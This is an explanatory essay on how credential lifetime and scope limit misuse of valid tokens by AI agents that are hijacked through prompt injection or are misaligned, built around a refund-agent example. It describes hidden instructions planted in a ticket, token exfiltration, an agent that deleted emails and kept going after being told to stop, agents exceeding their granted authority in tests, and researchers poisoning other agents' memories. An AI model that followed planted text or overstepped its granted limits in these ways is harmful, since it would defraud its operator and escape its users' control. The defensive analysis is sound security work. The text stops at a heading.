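# Misuse of valid credentials by hijacked or misaligned AI agents: lifetime, scope and per-call authorization

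## What a credential's lifetime and scope control

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other services, such as a mail server, a database or a payment system. Those services require each request to come with a credential, which is data (such as an access token or an API key) that they accept as proof that the sender may act. The issuer usually sets two limits on a credential. Its lifetime is the time until it expires, and its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Engineers developed both limits for ordinary software, largely with theft in mind. An agent can also misuse a valid credential that it properly holds, either because text it reads changes what it does or because it pursues a goal that its operator never set.

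For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders and sends refund requests to a payment service. Its token lasts 15 minutes and permits a refund on any of the shop's 10,000 orders, although only 50 are in today's queue. In one ticket, a customer has used white type on a white background to hide instructions to refund other orders as well.

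### How an agent calls a service

The rules for such calls predate AI agents. Hardt (2012) wrote *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* to replace the practice of giving outside applications a user's password, which left the user no way to restrict how long the applications kept access or how much they could reach. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. The owner of the data or money approves the access, the client is the program that wants it, the issuer (OAuth's "authorization server") creates the token, and the service (the "resource server") accepts it. In the refund example, the shop is the owner and the agent is the client.

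Agents have inherited this scheme. Anthropic introduced an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data in 2024, and its current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth. They leave authorization optional, but where a developer uses it over the web, a call typically runs like this:

1. The agent's client software sends a request without a token. The service refuses it, with an error that points to the issuer and can list the scopes the request needs.
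2. The client asks the issuer for a token and names the service it wants to use. Where the agent works for a user, the user approves the request in a browser.
3. The issuer sends back an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token for getting more of them later.
4. The client attaches the access token to every request that follows, and the service checks it each time.

If a token has expired, the service refuses the request and the client needs a new token. If the token is valid but lacks scopes the request needs, the service can list them, and the client can ask the issuer for a token that includes them along with the scopes it already had.

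Some tokens are bare reference numbers that the service looks up. Others carry their own data, and for these Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, a standard of 2021, fixed a common layout. Filled in for the refund agent, it would look like this:

| Field | Value in the refund example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | the shop's identity server | the issuer |
| sub | refund-agent | the party whose access the token represents |
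| client_id | refund-agent | the program that requested the token |
| aud | the payment service | the service that may accept the token |
| iat | 09:00 | time of issue |
| exp | 09:15 | time of expiry |
| jti | 7f3a91 | a serial number for this token |
| scope | refunds:create | the permitted actions, here a refund on any order |

The issuer signs the token, so nobody else can extend the expiry time or add a scope without invalidating the signature. On each call, the payment service checks that the signature is the issuer's, that the token names the payment service as its audience, and that the expiry time has not passed. Bertocci allows some leeway for clock differences, usually no more than a few minutes, which is not negligible for a 15-minute token. The token format requires an expiry time but sets no maximum lifetime. The sample token in the standard expires about 245 days after issue.

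The service then compares the scope with the requested action. No field records why the agent is making the call. Bertocci advises services to consider the scope together with "any other contextual information available", but leaves each service to decide how. A payment service that checks only the fields in the table therefore cannot distinguish a refund the shop wants from one a stranger has asked for.

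The refund agent's token is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that any party in possession of it can use without proving that it holds a secret key. Hardt notes that the basic OAuth 2.0 standard gives a service no way to confirm that the client presenting a token is the one that received it. The token's validity window is the 15 minutes from 09:00 to 09:15.

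When an access token expires, the agent can use a refresh token to get a new one automatically. A refresh token is a second, typically long-lasting credential that the client sends only to the issuer. Jones and Hardt's sample response pairs an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds with a refresh token, and under Hardt's rules the renewed token cannot exceed the scope that the owner originally granted. The Agentic AI Foundation, in its commentary on the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, notes that traditional OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time across several systems. An agent with a refresh token can therefore keep its access after a 15-minute access token expires.

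### Later theft and in-window misuse

Tokens leak from client software, which stores them, and from servers, which cache and log them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker who obtains one can send requests that appear legitimate to the service. Short lifetimes limit later theft, in which someone else uses a copied or leaked credential some time after its issue. Suppose a log file captures the refund agent's token at 09:04 and an intruder finds it that evening. The payment service rejects the token because it expired at 09:15. The document recommends short-lived tokens for this reason, and Jones and Hardt define "short" as one hour or less.

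Suppose instead that the agent opens the doctored ticket at 09:04, with eleven minutes left on its token, and follows the ticket's instructions. It requests refunds on orders outside its queue. Every check passes because the signature is genuine, the token is meant for this service and hasn't expired, and its scope covers all 10,000 orders. This is in-window misuse, in which a credential's rightful holder misuses it while it is still valid, either on its own initiative or because someone is steering it.

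A short lifetime does not always stop a thief. Token Security's *Why Short-Lived Credentials Alone Don't Solve Token Abuse* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells protection for machine credentials, rightly points out that ten minutes is enough time to copy sensitive data or create new identities. A service that could verify who was presenting the token would reject the thief, but it would still accept the refund agent, which is who it claims to be.

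Lifetime and scope can also fail independently. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) lists two separate weaknesses in how tokens are used in Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents. The protocol imposes no strict expiry for sensitive operations, so an attacker can store a leaked token and use it later. Its tokens are also typically coarse, so agents get more privileges than their work requires. The analysis is based on the protocol's design and earlier literature, not on recorded incidents. Both entries describe harm from an attacker with a leaked or compromised token, but coarse scope would help an agent that misuses its own token just as much.

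### The confused deputy

Programs misused their own valid authority long before language models existed. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

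The permission check worked as designed. In Hardy's analysis, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which one to use for each file. Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. Refusing every file name in SYSX would break legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added another. The engineers added a command that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

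Hardy's remedy was the capability, a ticket that both identifies an object and authorizes access to it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, but a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it.

The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it uses the shop's authority over 10,000 orders to follow instructions in text that a customer supplies. Its token resembles a capability in that presenting it is enough to gain access, but the token does not identify an order. The agent chooses the order separately, and the hidden lines in the ticket can influence that choice.

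Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post of December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre proposed treating it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The confusion is inherent because a language model takes in the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket as one run of text. The centre regards attempts to mark or train a boundary between them as overlays on a technology that has none. Tymshare's compiler, by contrast, had separate pieces of code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each.

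According to the news site The Record, the post's author concluded that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models and that some risk will always remain. That seems right about the model itself, but Hardy's tickets work outside the program they constrain, so a payment service could require a ticket for each order regardless of what the model had read. Whoever issues the tickets would then have to know which refunds the shop wanted.

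### Hijacked and misaligned agents

An agent that follows the hidden lines is hijacked, because an outsider is steering it. A misaligned agent, which can also misuse a token, pursues a goal or uses means that its operator did not intend, without an outsider steering it. NIST, the US standards institute, listed these dangers separately in a request for information published on 8 January (Federal Register, 2026). Some models do harm because they meet adversarial data, as in prompt injection. Others may harm security without adversarial input, because they pursue misaligned objectives or engage in "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose.

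The refund agent could also go wrong in this way if the shop rated it by how quickly it closes tickets. Customers stop writing once they have their money, so the agent might refund everyone in the queue, eligible or not. A filter would find no planted text. The improper refunds would all fall within the 50 orders that the shop assigned, so a token confined to those orders would permit them.

The two cases differ in who chooses the goal and when the misuse begins. An outsider chooses the hijacked agent's goal, and the misuse begins once the agent reads the planted text. The attacker does not need a copy of the token or need to know when it expires, because an agent reading tickets normally has a live token. A misaligned agent's goal comes from its training or its own reading of the task. Its misuse can begin at any point, and a capable agent might even wait until it held a token with an unusually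 wide scope. NIST also listed models with poisoned training data, which fall between the two cases because an outsider chose the goal but did so before the agent started work.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder noted in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Two of the paper's eight design principles apply directly to agents.

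Least privilege requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and it also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. The refund agent's token violates the principle because it gives access to 200 times as many orders as the day's work involves.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder also urged scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The payment service checks the token on every call, but the token itself is very nearly a remembered result. At 09:00 the issuer decided that the agent could make refunds, and the payment service relies on that decision until 09:15, whatever the agent has read in the meantime. A shorter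 lifetime makes the decision more recent but doesn't add a decision about each refund.

Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. This control does address the reason for access, because it gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. The closest equivalent in OAuth is the owner's approval, but in the refund example the owner gives it before the agent has opened any tickets.

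*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who replied to NIST that fundamental security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting. There are broadly three positions on which adaptation to rely on most. Advocates of short lifetimes want credentials to expire within minutes, so that a leaked copy soon stops working and the issuer can cut off access by declining to renew it. Others, including Token Security, put scope ahead of lifetime, which for the refund agent would mean a token that reaches only the 50 orders in its queue. Proponents of per-call authorization would trust no grant made in advance to an agent that reads strangers' text, and would require a separate decision for each refund, often with a single-use credential.

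## The case for short lifetimes

A credential stops working when it expires, even if nobody knows that a stranger has a copy. Other ways of withdrawing access depend on someone noticing a problem. For example, an administrator has to learn that a token leaked before revoking it. Expiry applies to every copy, including one left in a forgotten log file or pasted into a public repository.

Credentials often leak into public files. *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, a post by the identity software vendor ZITADEL, reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them still worked. If each had expired within an hour of issue, hardly any would still have worked by the time somebody found them.

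*OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, 2013) recommends token expiry because it reduces the impact of every kind of token leak. It suggests setting the lifetime according to the damage a leak could do, with a few minutes for payments and hours for reading a contact list. By that guidance, the refund agent's 15-minute lifetime is, if anything, a little long.

The current guidance, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (January 2025), keeps the reason for short lifetimes but gives it less prominence. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues value refresh tokens partly because they let an issuer keep access tokens short-lived and narrow in scope. But their main advice against stolen tokens is to tie each token to a secret key that the client holds, so that a copy is useless without the key, and to restrict each token to one service. IDPro, an association of identity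 specialists, ranks the measures similarly in *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*. It regards key-bound tokens and real-time revocation as the most secure practice, and suggests short-lived, narrow tokens to organizations that are not ready for either. The Model Context Protocol likewise recommends short-lived tokens (a "should" in standards language) but does not require them.

AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* says that customers do not have to revoke temporary credentials, which last from a few minutes to several hours, when they no longer need them. Google Cloud rates its short-lived tokens, which last an hour by default, as less risky than its long-lived keys, which do not expire by default.

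Protocols for communication between agents are less consistent. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) counts a missing limit on token lifetime as a vulnerability in itself. CORAL, one of the protocols it examines, gives tokens a 24-hour lifetime by default. Another, ACP, recommends short lifetimes but leaves enforcement optional.

### Later theft in numbers

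How much protection a short lifetime gives depends on how quickly thieves act. Suppose that the delay between a token's issue and a thief's first attempt to use it follows an exponential distribution, in which the thief is as likely to strike in the next hour as in any later one, given that no attempt has come yet. If the mean delay is *m* and the token's lifetime is *L*, the chance that the token still works is

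1 − e^(−L/m)

The table assumes a mean delay of either 24 hours, which might fit an intruder who searches old logs, or five minutes, which might fit one whose software tries each token soon after capturing it.

| Token lifetime | Chance it still works, mean delay 24 hours | Chance it still works, mean delay 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 hour | 4.1% | nearly 100% |
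| 15 minutes | 1.0% | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 0.35% | 63% |

Of 1,000 tokens stolen by the slow thief, about 632 would still work when used if they lasted a day, but only three or four if they lasted five minutes. Once the lifetime is much shorter than the mean delay, the chance that a stolen token still works is close to L/m, so halving the lifetime roughly halves the risk. The table counts the delay from the moment of issue. If the delay began instead with a theft at a random point in the token's life, the slow thief's chance would be 37% with a day-long token and about half the listed value with each of the others.

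Cutting a token's lifetime from a day to an hour does almost nothing to stop a fast thief, and even a five-minute token is still valid more often than not when the thief uses it. Prompt injection makes fast theft easier when the token belongs to an agent. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, warn that it can lead to the theft of an agent's credentials. An attacker could hide instructions in a refund ticket for the agent to send its token to an outside address, where a program could use it within seconds.

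### Validity left over after a task

Most tokens are not stolen, but many outlive the work they were for. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, puts a number on this. Artis imagines 100 agents working at once, on tasks of two minutes each, with tokens that last 15 minutes. Each task leaves behind a token with 13 minutes to run. Over 1,000 cycles a day, Artis arrives at 21,666 agent-hours in which a stolen credential would remain valid for work that had already finished:

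100 agents × 1,000 cycles × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes, or about 21,667 hours

The multiplication is right but the inputs don't fit together. A day has 1,440 minutes, so an agent can complete at most 720 two-minute tasks one after another. The corrected total is

100 agents × 720 cycles × 13 minutes = 936,000 minutes, or 15,600 hours

That is 28% lower but still a lot. It would mean that at any moment 100 tokens were in use and another 650 were still valid after the tasks they were issued for had finished.

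The scenario makes the danger look greater than it is in two ways. First, the agent requests a new token for every task. If it kept one token for the full 15 minutes and used it for seven tasks in a row, only about a minute would be left over. Second, the total measures only the opportunity for misuse. A leftover token does no harm until somebody gets hold of it, and a thief who has one of an agent's tokens gains little from six more with the same permissions. The estimate is best read as a count of leftover tokens that could leak and would be useful only to a thief. Read that way, it supports Artis's conclusion, because nobody loses anything when a token for finished work stops working.

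### Renewal as a checkpoint

Short lifetimes also help control the agent itself, not just thieves. Each time a token expires, the client has to go back to the issuer, which can refuse a new one.

Short lifetimes matter because many tokens are hard to cancel. A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer, so it may keep accepting the token after the issuer has withdrawn access. Lodderstedt's 2013 threat model describes a workaround called "passive revocation", in which the issuer cancels the refresh token and access ends when the current access token expires. If the shop notices odd refunds at 09:05 and disables the agent, the payment service will still accept the agent's current token until it expires at 09:15, but the agent will not get another. With a 24-hour token, the agent could keep its access for most of a day after being disabled.

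Microsoft similarly describes renewal as an opportunity to re-evaluate policy, and gives a disabled user account as one reason to refuse. At AWS, a user can get new temporary credentials only while still holding the necessary permissions. But a stolen credential can remain usable until it expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reports that an attacker's access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator revokes a user's sessions in Microsoft's identity service. AWS's temporary credentials cannot be revoked before they expire, but an administrator can remove the permissions behind them in the meantime. This works because AWS evaluates those permissions at each request, as its *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains.

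Renewal is only as secure as the credential the client presents for it. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that a refresh token is an attractive target because it represents everything the owner granted to the client. They require issuers to protect the refresh tokens of clients that cannot store a secret securely, either by binding the tokens to a key or by rotating them. Model Context Protocol requires rotation for such clients. Under rotation, the issuer replaces the refresh token at every renewal and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real client both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token. The issuer can't tell which one is the thief, so it cancels the current token as well, and the client has to obtain approval again. Google Cloud forbids using a service account's short-lived token to create its own successor, since a thief could otherwise renew a stolen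 token indefinitely.

Refresh tokens may also last too long. Watson (2026) notes in the draft standard *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* that OAuth 2.0 has no rule about when they expire. Many issuers have begun to shorten their lifetimes, partly because some access is too sensitive to grant indefinitely.

A stray copy of a credential expires even if nobody detects it, but the issuer will refuse a renewal only if someone has detected a problem. If the refund agent opens the doctored ticket at 09:04 and nobody notices, the issuer has no reason to refuse at 09:15, and the automatic renewal goes through.

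Microsoft's experience raises a further doubt about short lifetimes as a means of revocation. The company found that shortening them made its services less pleasant and less reliable "without eliminating risks". Some of its services now subscribe to important events, such as a password reset or a disabled account, and reject affected tokens before they expire. This is meant to happen in near real time, but it can take up to 15 minutes. Because these tokens can be rejected early, they can last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports on an August announcement extending the approach to service principals, the identities that Microsoft assigns to applications instead of people.

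When somebody knows that something is wrong, this is plainly better than waiting for a one-hour token to expire, but it could be worse when nobody knows that a token has been copied. Under the 24-hour assumption above, a thief would find a 28-hour token still working 69% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a one-hour token. Microsoft says that the longer lifetime does not affect security, and its services can also reject a token that arrives from outside an approved network. That would stop many thieves even if nobody detects the theft, but only where the customer has set up such a rule and the service enforces it.

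### Expiry by the clock and expiry by the task

An issuer can make a credential expire at a fixed time or when the agent finishes its task. ZITADEL recommends tying lifetime to the task, arguing that a service cannot distinguish an agent that is still working from someone replaying its old token.

GitHub, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, limits a token's lifetime by both job and time. It creates a token at the start of each job, and the token expires when the job finishes. There is also a time limit of six hours on GitHub's own machines. On a customer's machines, a job can run for up to five days, but GitHub will refresh its token for no more than 24 hours.

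Suppose the refund agent starts at 09:00 and works through its queue in 40 minutes. With 15-minute tokens, it renews at 09:15 and 09:30, and the last token stays valid until 09:45, five minutes after the agent has finished. If the queue takes only six minutes, the first token stays valid for nine minutes after the agent has finished. A task-bound token would expire when the agent finishes, at 09:40 in the first case and 09:06 in the second.

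However, task-based expiry needs a reliable signal that the task has ended. If the agent's process crashes at 09:10, it may never send one, so GitHub's clock limit is a useful backstop. The signal also has to reach the payment service. The issuer fixes a signed token's expiry time in advance, so the service must either check with the issuer that the token is still valid or rely on short-lived tokens that the issuer renews only while the task is running. ZITADEL suggests this kind of short expiry with renewal, plus revocation when the run ends.

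Artis's own design has similar parts. Tokens last five minutes by default. An agent with a longer task can renew its token up to a set number of times, but never for a wider scope, and the issuer logs every renewal. The five-minute limit alone would not achieve the near-zero leftover validity that Artis promises. With two-minute tasks, each token would stay valid for three minutes after its task ended, which adds up to 3,600 agent-hours a day across 100 agents. The design therefore also revokes each token at the end of its task. Artis specifies that a revocation should take effect in under 30 seconds, which would cut the total to less than 600 agent-hours a day.

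A token that expires when its task ends can still be long-lived. A GitHub job that runs for five hours has a valid token for all five. Tying expiry to the task keeps the token from outlasting the work, but a short lifetime with a real check at each renewal also lets the issuer intervene while the task is running.

### What short lifetimes cost

Every renewal is a request to the issuer. One hundred agents running around the clock would make 2,400 renewals a day with one-hour tokens and 28,800 with five-minute tokens. That load is small for a large identity service, but the dependence on the service may matter more. During a ten-minute outage, all of the five-minute tokens would expire, compared with about a sixth of the one-hour tokens. Microsoft accordingly lists less frequent renewal as a gain in resilience. Subramanian and Sengupta consider forced renewal every five minutes as one way to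 revoke an agent's access, and they name the added delay as its drawback. They think checking a token's status online is usually an acceptable alternative, although that adds a network request to the check itself.

Lodderstedt warned that short lifetimes also require the issuer and the service to keep their clocks more closely synchronized. A service that tolerates two minutes of clock error will accept a five-minute token for seven minutes.

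Tokens can also expire in the middle of a task. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol documents how clients can request refresh tokens, which the Agentic AI Foundation presents as support for long-running agent work. Where renewal isn't available, a strict limit can push people towards a less safe method. GitHub tells customers whose jobs run longer than 24 hours to use a personal access token or another method. Google Cloud prefers short-lived tokens, but where production systems use long-lived keys, it recommends replacing them regularly rather than setting expiry times, because an expired key could cause an outage.

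### The agent as a valid holder

The main objection to relying on short lifetimes is that the calculation for later theft depends on a delay, and a hijacked or misaligned agent has none. With zero delay, the formula gives a 100% chance that the token works, whether it lasts five minutes or a day. A shorter lifetime can still limit how much the agent does before the token expires, but that amount depends on the agent's speed.

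The standards were designed to counter other kinds of attacker. Lodderstedt and colleagues list five types, including people who run malicious websites, people who control the network and people who acquire an access token. Some may also operate registered clients. None of the five is an honest client that follows instructions in a stranger's text. Binding a token to a key stops only people who hold the token without the key, and the same guidance acknowledges that corrupted client software can give an attacker both.

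Advocates can reply that nobody designed expiry to be the only protection against misuse of valid credentials. Lodderstedt wrote in 2013 that expiry "complements and strengthens other security measures", and the later guidance lists it as one of several. I find no flaw in this defence of short lifetimes, but it concedes that they cannot be the main protection against misuse before a credential expires.

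Several organizations that promote short-lived credentials acknowledge that short lifetimes alone do not prevent misuse by an agent. Akeyless, which sells such credentials, states in *Prompt Injection Protection for AI Agents* that its approach does not by itself stop an agent from following bad instructions with valid permissions. It calls for a layered design with narrow permissions and human approval of high-impact actions. NHIMG, a group that studies machine identities, likewise warns that "short-lived does not mean low-impact". ZITADEL treats an agent that misuses a broad grant as a separate problem from a token that outlives its task, and its remedy for the first is to give the agent less authority from the start. Artis, by contrast, bases the numerical case for short lifetimes entirely on stolen credentials and does not discuss prompt injection, although the proposed tokens would also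 limit an agent to the resource and action its task requires.

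## The case for narrow permissions

A service refuses any request outside a credential's scope, no matter who controls the agent or how fast it works. If the refund agent's token covered only the 50 orders in its queue, the payment service would reject a refund on any other order at 09:04 just as it would at 09:14. The service would not need to detect the hidden lines in the ticket or work out why the agent made the request. The main advantage of a narrow scope over a short lifetime is that it restricts even an agent that acts at once, before its credential expires.

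AWS uses similar reasoning in its guidance on agents' access, which tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it holds. The guidance describes four ways this could go wrong. An agent might delete production data that it mistakes for temporary files, or data in regular use that it wrongly concludes is unused. Planted text might lead it to change a database it was only meant to query. Or somebody might tamper with one of its tools so that the tool copies data elsewhere. A filter for planted text would address only the database change. Read-only permissions would prevent that change and both deletions, whatever their cause, but stopping the copying requires a limit on what the agent can read.

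An instruction to the agent is a much weaker limit than a narrow permission. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how, in February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to a large email inbox. Yue told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent started deleting messages and continued after Yue told it to stop. No outsider was involved; the agent had apparently lost the instruction when it condensed the inbox to fit the model's working memory. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletions even after the instruction was lost.

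The same article reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and SANS, a security training organization, respond to this risk by treating prompt instructions as suggestions and relying on "default-deny", under which a system refuses everything that no rule expressly permits.

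### The dimensions of scope

A scope can limit at least five things about an agent's requests:

| Dimension | What it limits | A limit for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | the kind of action | refunds, but not new charges |
| Resource | the things it can act on | the 50 orders in today's queue |
| Amount | the size of the action | no more than the customer paid |
| Recipient | who can benefit | the card that paid for the order |
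| Count | how often it can act | one refund per order |

The refund agent's current scope, `refunds:create`, limits only the operation. To see what the other limits add, suppose every order cost $60 and each refund request states its own amount.

| What the token permits | Orders within reach | Most the agent can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of any size on any order | 10,000 | no limit |
| Refunds of any size on the queued orders | 50 | no limit |
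| Refunds on the queued orders, up to the price paid | 50 | $3,000 |

Restricting the token to the 50 orders in the queue puts the other 99.5% out of reach, but the agent could still refund $5,000 on a $60 order. Limiting the shop's loss also requires a cap on the total refunded on each order, because a cap on each request would still allow ten refunds of $60 on the same order. With the per-order cap, the agent can pay out at most 50 × $60 = $3,000, whether it takes two seconds or the full 15 minutes. Without the queue restriction, the same cap would allow up to $600,000 across all 10,000 orders.

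Limits on totals and counts are harder to enforce than limits on the operation or the order. The payment service can check those by comparing the request with the token, but to check a total it also needs a record of earlier refunds. It should keep that record for each order, not for each token. Otherwise the agent would get a new allowance with every renewal and could refund all 50 orders again every 15 minutes.

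Limiting who can receive a refund makes an attack less attractive. If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, a customer who hijacks the agent can't collect other people's money. The maximum payout stays the same, so the shop could still lose up to $3,000 to someone who only wanted to cause trouble.

### Deriving a narrower credential

An issuer does not need to define a new set of permissions for every task. It can start with a broad set and add restrictions. In AWS's system, a role is a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. When the program requests temporary credentials for a role, it can attach a session policy, which restricts those credentials alone. The credentials then permit only what both the role and the session policy allow. If *R* is the set of requests that the role permits and *S* is the set that the session policy permits, the effective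 permissions *E* are their intersection:

E = R ∩ S

Suppose the payment service worked this way. The shop's role permits refunds on all 10,000 orders, and a session policy permits both refunds and new charges on the 50 queued orders. The resulting credential permits refunds on those 50 orders but no charges, because the role doesn't include them. A session policy can only remove permissions, so even a badly written one can't give the agent more than the role permits.

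AWS's sample code requests credentials for a data role and attaches a standard read-only policy. For the next hour, the agent can use those credentials only to read, even if the role also permits writing and deleting. The same method can give each of an agent's tools different credentials. The refund agent's order-lookup tool, for example, would not need permission to issue refunds.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, does not narrow permissions in this way automatically. Each agent has an execution role, whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. AWS says customers cannot use the runtime configuration to narrow this role for a single invocation, and advises them to have the agent's code request narrower credentials for each tool. The execution role then needs little more than permission to request those credentials and do routine tasks such as writing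 logs.

The weak point of this arrangement is that the agent's own code narrows the permissions. A program that leaves out the session policy gets everything the role permits. If the language model can run its own commands under the execution role, planted text could lead it to request the broader credentials. It is safer for ordinary program code, out of the model's reach, to request the credentials. The role should also be narrow enough that misuse of its full permissions would be tolerable.

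The shop's queue software, rather than the agent, should choose the 50 orders the token covers. If the agent can request a token for any order it names, an attacker can use hidden instructions to make it name the orders they want, and the narrow token protects nothing. If the queue software supplies the list, a dishonest customer could add an order only by getting a ticket for it into the queue.

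### Default roles on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Two groups of security researchers showed in 2026 how far an agent's temporary credentials can reach when its role is too broad. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the AgentCore starter toolkit, which sets up an agent and can create its role automatically. The automatic roles were not confined to the agent's own resources but applied across the customer's AWS account. An attacker who compromised one agent could use its permissions to:

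- read and alter the memories of other agents, which hold their conversations with users
- download the software images of other agents and of unrelated programs, including source code
- run code through any of the account's code interpreters, which have roles of their own and may have greater permissions than the agent
- start any other agent, including one with higher privileges

Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode".

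Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, published similar findings on 8 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, explains that the temporary credentials of one publicly reachable agent gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could list the agents, download their source code, read private conversations and call agents that were never meant to be public. They could also retrieve the API keys and other secrets that agents used to connect to outside services.

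The stolen credentials expired after some hours, but the instructions that the researchers had used them to write into other agents' long-term memory remained. Users would have gone on talking to what looked like their company's usual agent. A shorter lifetime would have left an attacker less time to write these instructions but would not have prevented access to any of the other agents. Cornelißen points out that a role confined to one agent's resources would have limited the damage to that agent.

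AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". After Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Zenity reported an overly broad default role on 12 January 2026 and found its permissions unchanged on 22 June. When Zenity checked again on 29 September, the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's secrets store, and AWS had narrowed other permissions too. Zenity does not know exactly when AWS made the change.

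AWS does not accept that Zenity found a vulnerability, and a spokesperson told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior". Customers could write narrower roles, and the documentation warned them to. But people often keep a default because it works, and a warning does not restrict an agent whose owner hasn't read it. AWS later tightened the default, which shows that it could be narrower.

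The two findings show that a temporary credential can still give access to nearly all the information an organization's agents hold. Both come from researchers' demonstrations, so they do not establish how many companies ran production agents with these roles or whether anyone attacked them.

### Harm inside a narrow scope

One objection to relying on scope is that an agent can do harm while staying within it. Suppose that 35 of the 50 customers in the queue are entitled to refunds. An agent that refunds everyone to close tickets quickly, as in the earlier example, would also pay the other 15, at a cost of $900. The agent could also do harm by refusing the 35 refunds that customers are owed, since permission to issue refunds can't make it issue them.

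Advocates of narrow permissions can accept this. AWS recommends designing permissions around the harm that would be acceptable if an agent went beyond its intended use, as well as around what the agent needs for its work. The refund agent's scope lets the shop make that judgement in advance. If the shop can tolerate an improper payout of $900, it can let the agent work alone. If not, it can restrict the agent to orders under $20 and have an employee handle the rest. With the original token, the shop could not have put a figure on the possible loss.

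This reply works well for an agent that performs many small actions, because the shop can cap each one and their total. It is much less reassuring when the job itself requires a dangerous permission. An agent that retires old databases needs permission to delete databases, and deleting the wrong one may take a single call. A later section examines a deletion at the company PocketOS. A scope that names only the databases due for retirement protects the others, but somebody has to compile that list correctly.

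Individually harmless permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports on a test by Skyhawk Security, a cloud security vendor. Skyhawk says its attacking agent began with low-privilege access and took control of an unnamed company's entire AWS organization within seconds. The target company had already trimmed its permissions and fixed the critical problems that its security software had found. According to Skyhawk, the attack needed only a chain of individually legitimate permissions, without any misconfiguration or excessive privilege.

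This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the claim that no privilege was excessive depends on looking at each permission separately. A low-privilege role that leads to control of the whole organization is not narrow in any useful sense. The case is therefore stronger evidence against reviewing permissions one at a time than against narrow scope. Similarly, a hijacked agent that handles tickets at the shop could send customers' addresses to a stranger if it had permission to look up addresses and to send email, even though each permission seems reasonable on its own.

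People are poor at tracing such combinations through thousands of rules, but software is well suited to it. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that a new AWS service called Greenlight examines agents' access controls using automated reasoning, which applies formal logic. In principle, this kind of analysis can establish everything a set of rules permits, including combinations nobody has tried. Someone still has to specify which actions should be forbidden, for example that customers' addresses must never leave the company.

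### Coarse permissions

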